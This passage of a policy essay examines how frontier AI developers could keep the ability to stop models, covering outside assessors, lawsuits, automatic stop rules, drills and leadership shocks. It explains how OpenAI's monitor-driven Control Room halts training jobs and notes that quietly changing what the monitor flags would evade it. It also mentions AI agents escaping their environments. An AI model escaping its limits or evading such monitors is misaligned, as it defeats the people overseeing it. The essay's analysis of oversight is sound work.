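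METR soon used that right. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

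Outside access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that a larger one, above twofold, was plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. The difference is small, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and outsiders would not otherwise have known how close to it the company thought it was.

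OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a few models, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which outsiders know least about.

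Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI refuses. Employees OpenAI has not pre-approved can contact them, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

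Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which would have ended Goodfire's independence as an assessor, but Goodfire declined.

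Either company can end its arrangement. A new chief executive of OpenAI could let the pilots expire. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges the ties. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's right to publish answers part of the criticism, but only while the arrangement lasts.

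An assessor that needs a developer's fees may also hesitate to criticise that developer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, only computing power and equipment. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without any one developer's goodwill. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture earns its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than METR does.

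If a developer dismissed an assessor such as METR, the assessor could at least announce that it had lost its access, which would alert customers, regulators and staff. It is uncertain how much they would do about it. DeepMind disbanded its panel of health reviewers and did not bring it back.

### Attorneys general and regulators

A new chief executive at OpenAI could not cancel the California attorney general's lawsuit over the escapes of the company's agents. If the attorney general wins, any safeguards the court orders will bind whoever runs the company. The attorney general can also go to court over the terms OpenAI accepted when it restructured, including those on changes of control.

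Lawsuits are useful against a company whose priorities have changed permanently, but they take months, so they are little help when somebody needs to stop a model immediately. They also depend on who holds office, because voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a successor could drop a case or enforce the terms less strictly.

The US government acted much faster when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Anthropic's leaders had little say, and new leaders would have had no more. But President Trump has said he does not want to slow AI development, and a government that wanted a model for its own purposes might support a new owner who wanted to release it.

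A law could also protect assessors' access, which a new chief executive could let lapse if it rested only on an agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, including one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect contracts to come first, as they did in banking, where New York's banks let their clearing house examine them, and suspend or expel those that failed, before any statute required it. But the researchers admit that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

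### Stop rules fixed in advance

Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. AI developers have written stop rules too, but some of those rules leave far more to judgement than others.

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model depends heavily on judgment, because someone must first decide that the model is Critical. In July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have been Critical. In August, OpenAI said for the first time that it could not rule out that a model was Critical, but it was referring to a different model. New leaders could avoid a halt by asking for more tests, without changing the rule.

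The 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts is harder to avoid than the rule for Critical models, because doubt about an alert leads to a pause rather than more meetings.

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job with no human decision at all. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or suspends the job itself.
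2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.
4. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

In a governance crisis, a leader who wanted to keep a model running could not do it by turning off OpenAI's Control Room. Engineers would have to rebuild the software, and several people would know. Changing what the monitoring model treats as dangerous would be easier and might look like routine maintenance. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but OpenAI uses separate tools to withdraw models that customers use.

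Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stop rule for the pace of development. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a model, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule on which checks must be complete before the next big step. They concede that people would still have discretion in defining the trigger and deciding whether events have met it, so they want an outsider to do the verifying.

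One proposal is to give every AI agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless a named owner renews it. The same idea could work for training runs. Each run might need two new signatures every week, one from somebody the chief executive cannot dismiss. If a leadership dispute left nobody sure whose signature counted, the run would stop, whereas under most present rules it would continue. The drawback is that anyone able to withhold a signature could threaten to stop the run to get their way in the dispute.

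### Rehearsing a stop

The automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September 2026 had presumably seemed sound in theory. A company can find such failures earlier by rehearsing, but there are several things to rehearse, and testing one reveals little about the others.

The easiest thing to check is whether the machinery for stopping a job works. Ten successful tests in a row are weak evidence, because a stop that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Weekly tests for a year would be much stronger evidence, since a stop that failed one time in ten would have a 0.4% chance of passing all 52. Control Room takes 35 seconds to stop a job, so testing it every week on an unimportant job would cause almost no disruption. These probabilities apply to a real emergency only if the tests resemble one, so some tests should use large jobs and be run without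 warning.

Testing whether the company can manage without particular people is harder. The organisers could choose an engineer at random to pause or roll back the model, and forbid the system's designers to help. A dispute over authority is the hardest thing to rehearse. The chief executive would tell staff to continue a training run while the Safety and Security Committee ordered them to stop, and the company would see whom the engineers obeyed and how long they took to decide. Lawyers could then settle whose order stands before a real dispute arises. Nothing public suggests that any developer has tried this.

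OpenAI's safety framework has given drills less priority since 2025. The embedded assessors would be well placed to observe drills, since they are already on site and can publish. But the tasks OpenAI has announced for them concern how its models behave and whether its monitors notice, and none appears to include measuring how long a stop takes.

### A four-part test

Companies often answer questions about control by describing a process, but Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter standard. An answer must name the person who made or will make the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that somebody else can measure, and identify a stop that the company has used or has tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop can meet the last requirement by saying so. Naming a committee or a job title is not enough, because it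 leaves nobody who can be asked afterwards to explain the choice.

Public documents allow a rough application to OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | No. The chief executive or an unnamed delegate decides, and other duties belong to committees, job titles and subsidiaries | No. The safety policy gives duties to job titles and the board, and it is unclear who has the last word on a release |
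| Date | Yes, for its frameworks, Control Room and assessors | Yes, for each version of its policy and for METR's access |
| Number | Partly. It gives times for stopping a job, but not how many decisions staff challenged or changed | Partly. It has counted some incidents, but not challenged or changed decisions |
| Stop used or tested | Yes, for training pauses that managers appear to have ordered | Yes, for a pause in releasing new advanced models |

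The first requirement, that the documents name a person, matters when the leadership changes, even though everyone knows who runs OpenAI now. A title passes to a successor automatically, with no change to the documents. If the documents named a person, the company would have to publish a new name, and outsiders would have an obvious moment to ask whether the new decision-maker accepted the old rules.

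Both companies meet the last requirement for stops that their own leaders wanted or at least accepted. Neither has shown that a stop would hold against the chief executive's wishes. The closest evidence is Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's committee twice requested a delay, but he said nobody resisted.

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no developer had described who outside the company could stop anything. Their claim overlooks OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which formally belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

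### Five shocks

The table below is an assessment of which of OpenAI's arrangements, as they stood in December 2026, would still work after each of five shocks. Cells marked "E" rest on evidence, either an event at a developer or a published legal term, and cells marked "J" are judgements.

| Shock | Detection | Formal authority | Will | Technical means | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive replaced | Monitors and assessors (J) | Safety and Security Committee (E) | The committee, if it holds firm (J) | Control Room (J) | 30-minute rule, until someone changes it (J) |
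| Board replaced | Monitors and assessors (J) | On-call staff, for single jobs (J) | None reliable (J) | Saved versions of models (E) | 30-minute rule (J) |
| Company sold | None assured (E) | Attorneys general, through the courts (E) | None reliable (J) | Control Room, if its engineers stay (J) | None assured (J) |
| Funding withdrawn | Assessors with their own funding (J) | Safety and Security Committee (J) | None reliable (J) | Control Room for a pause, nothing for retraining (J) | Control Room, for a pause (J) |
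| Safety staff leave together | Monitors and assessors (J) | Chief executive and committee (E) | Managers, under outside pressure (E) | Saved versions and other engineers (E) | Control Room (J) |

Only seven of the 25 cells are based on evidence, and some of that evidence is weak. The agreement with California's attorney general supports the cells on the committee's authority after a change of chief executive and on the attorney general's role in a sale. Two more are based on OpenAI's restoration of an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day in 2025, after its board had changed and many safety staff had left. The cell on detection after a sale is based on a single case, DeepMind's health reviewers, who did not oversee frontier models. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 support the other two, but its safety staff had left over months, and a company that lost all its safety staff in a week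 might do much worse.

The row on lost funding rests entirely on judgement, because no frontier developer is known to have lost its funding while it had a dangerous model to correct. Cutting monitoring would be an obvious way to save money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls the computing it needs, roughly a fifth of the computing it covers, "a severe efficiency tax". Anthropic's table would show better detection, because METR sees more there, at least until a new leader ended METR's access.

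Safeguards for a leader's willingness to stop are the weakest. A company can write the authority to stop into a contract and build the technical means into software, but it can't secure willingness in either way. The nearest substitute is a rule that work stops unless someone acts to continue it, which works without a willing leader until somebody tries to change the rule.

Several shocks could also happen at once. A sale could bring a new chief executive and a walkout within days, as nearly happened when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023. The old board's committee might then have no company to supervise, and the assessors might have no agreement to work under. Control Room would probably last longest because it blocks output when it fails. However, it can only stop a model, not repair it, and it would not cover copies that the buyer ran on its own systems.

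### Objections

Most assessors can issue warnings and publish findings but cannot stop a developer from acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose replacing them with supervisors who could block a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents operate outside a closed environment. All the developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. The supervisors' power to block would take effect only once enough developers had signed up, so that the first to sign would not be penalised.

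OpenAI already has a partial safeguard of this kind. Even if OpenAI's executives would prefer otherwise, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The published terms let Transluce go to the committee over disputes about its access or redactions, but they do not cover what happens if it finds something urgent partway through its work. Even a supervisor with strong powers may not use them. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

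Fixed rules will also cause needless halts, usually far more than necessary ones. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 jobs a year, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will stop about 109 jobs, about 100 of them harmless. The company will hardly notice if each mistake delays one job by an hour. But if each one stopped all training for two weeks, the company could never train anything, and its leaders would soon abolish the rule. Automatic rules are therefore best for short stops that affect a single job, and people should decide whether to extend or widen a stop.

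Giving anyone a power that others can't take away is also risky. A supervisor or a committee can be wrong, and a safeguard against bad new leaders will also constrain good ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the supervisor's emergency stop to a short period that only an independent body could extend, allow a fast appeal, and appoint supervisors for fixed terms. These limits seem sensible, and so does keeping the protected power narrow. A protected power to stop is safer than one to carry on, because a mistaken stop usually wastes time and money, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. A mistaken stop could still delay an urgent repair or let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic's founders have a much broader power, because their special share helps them keep control of the whole company, whatever they decide to do with it.

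The last objection concerns staff. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 because staff were free to leave. Making it harder for people to move, for instance through agreements between developers not to hire one another's staff, could protect future boards, but it would also help a chief executive who insisted on releasing a dangerous model. Researchers who can find another job within a week are among the few people such an executive has to listen to, and the fear of losing them may have encouraged OpenAI to pause in August 2026.

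A staff threat to leave works only if many employees know about the danger, agree that it is serious, and have time to organize. In 2023, staff took about three days to unite behind such a threat. A release takes minutes, so the threat could stop a reckless release only if something else delayed it first.
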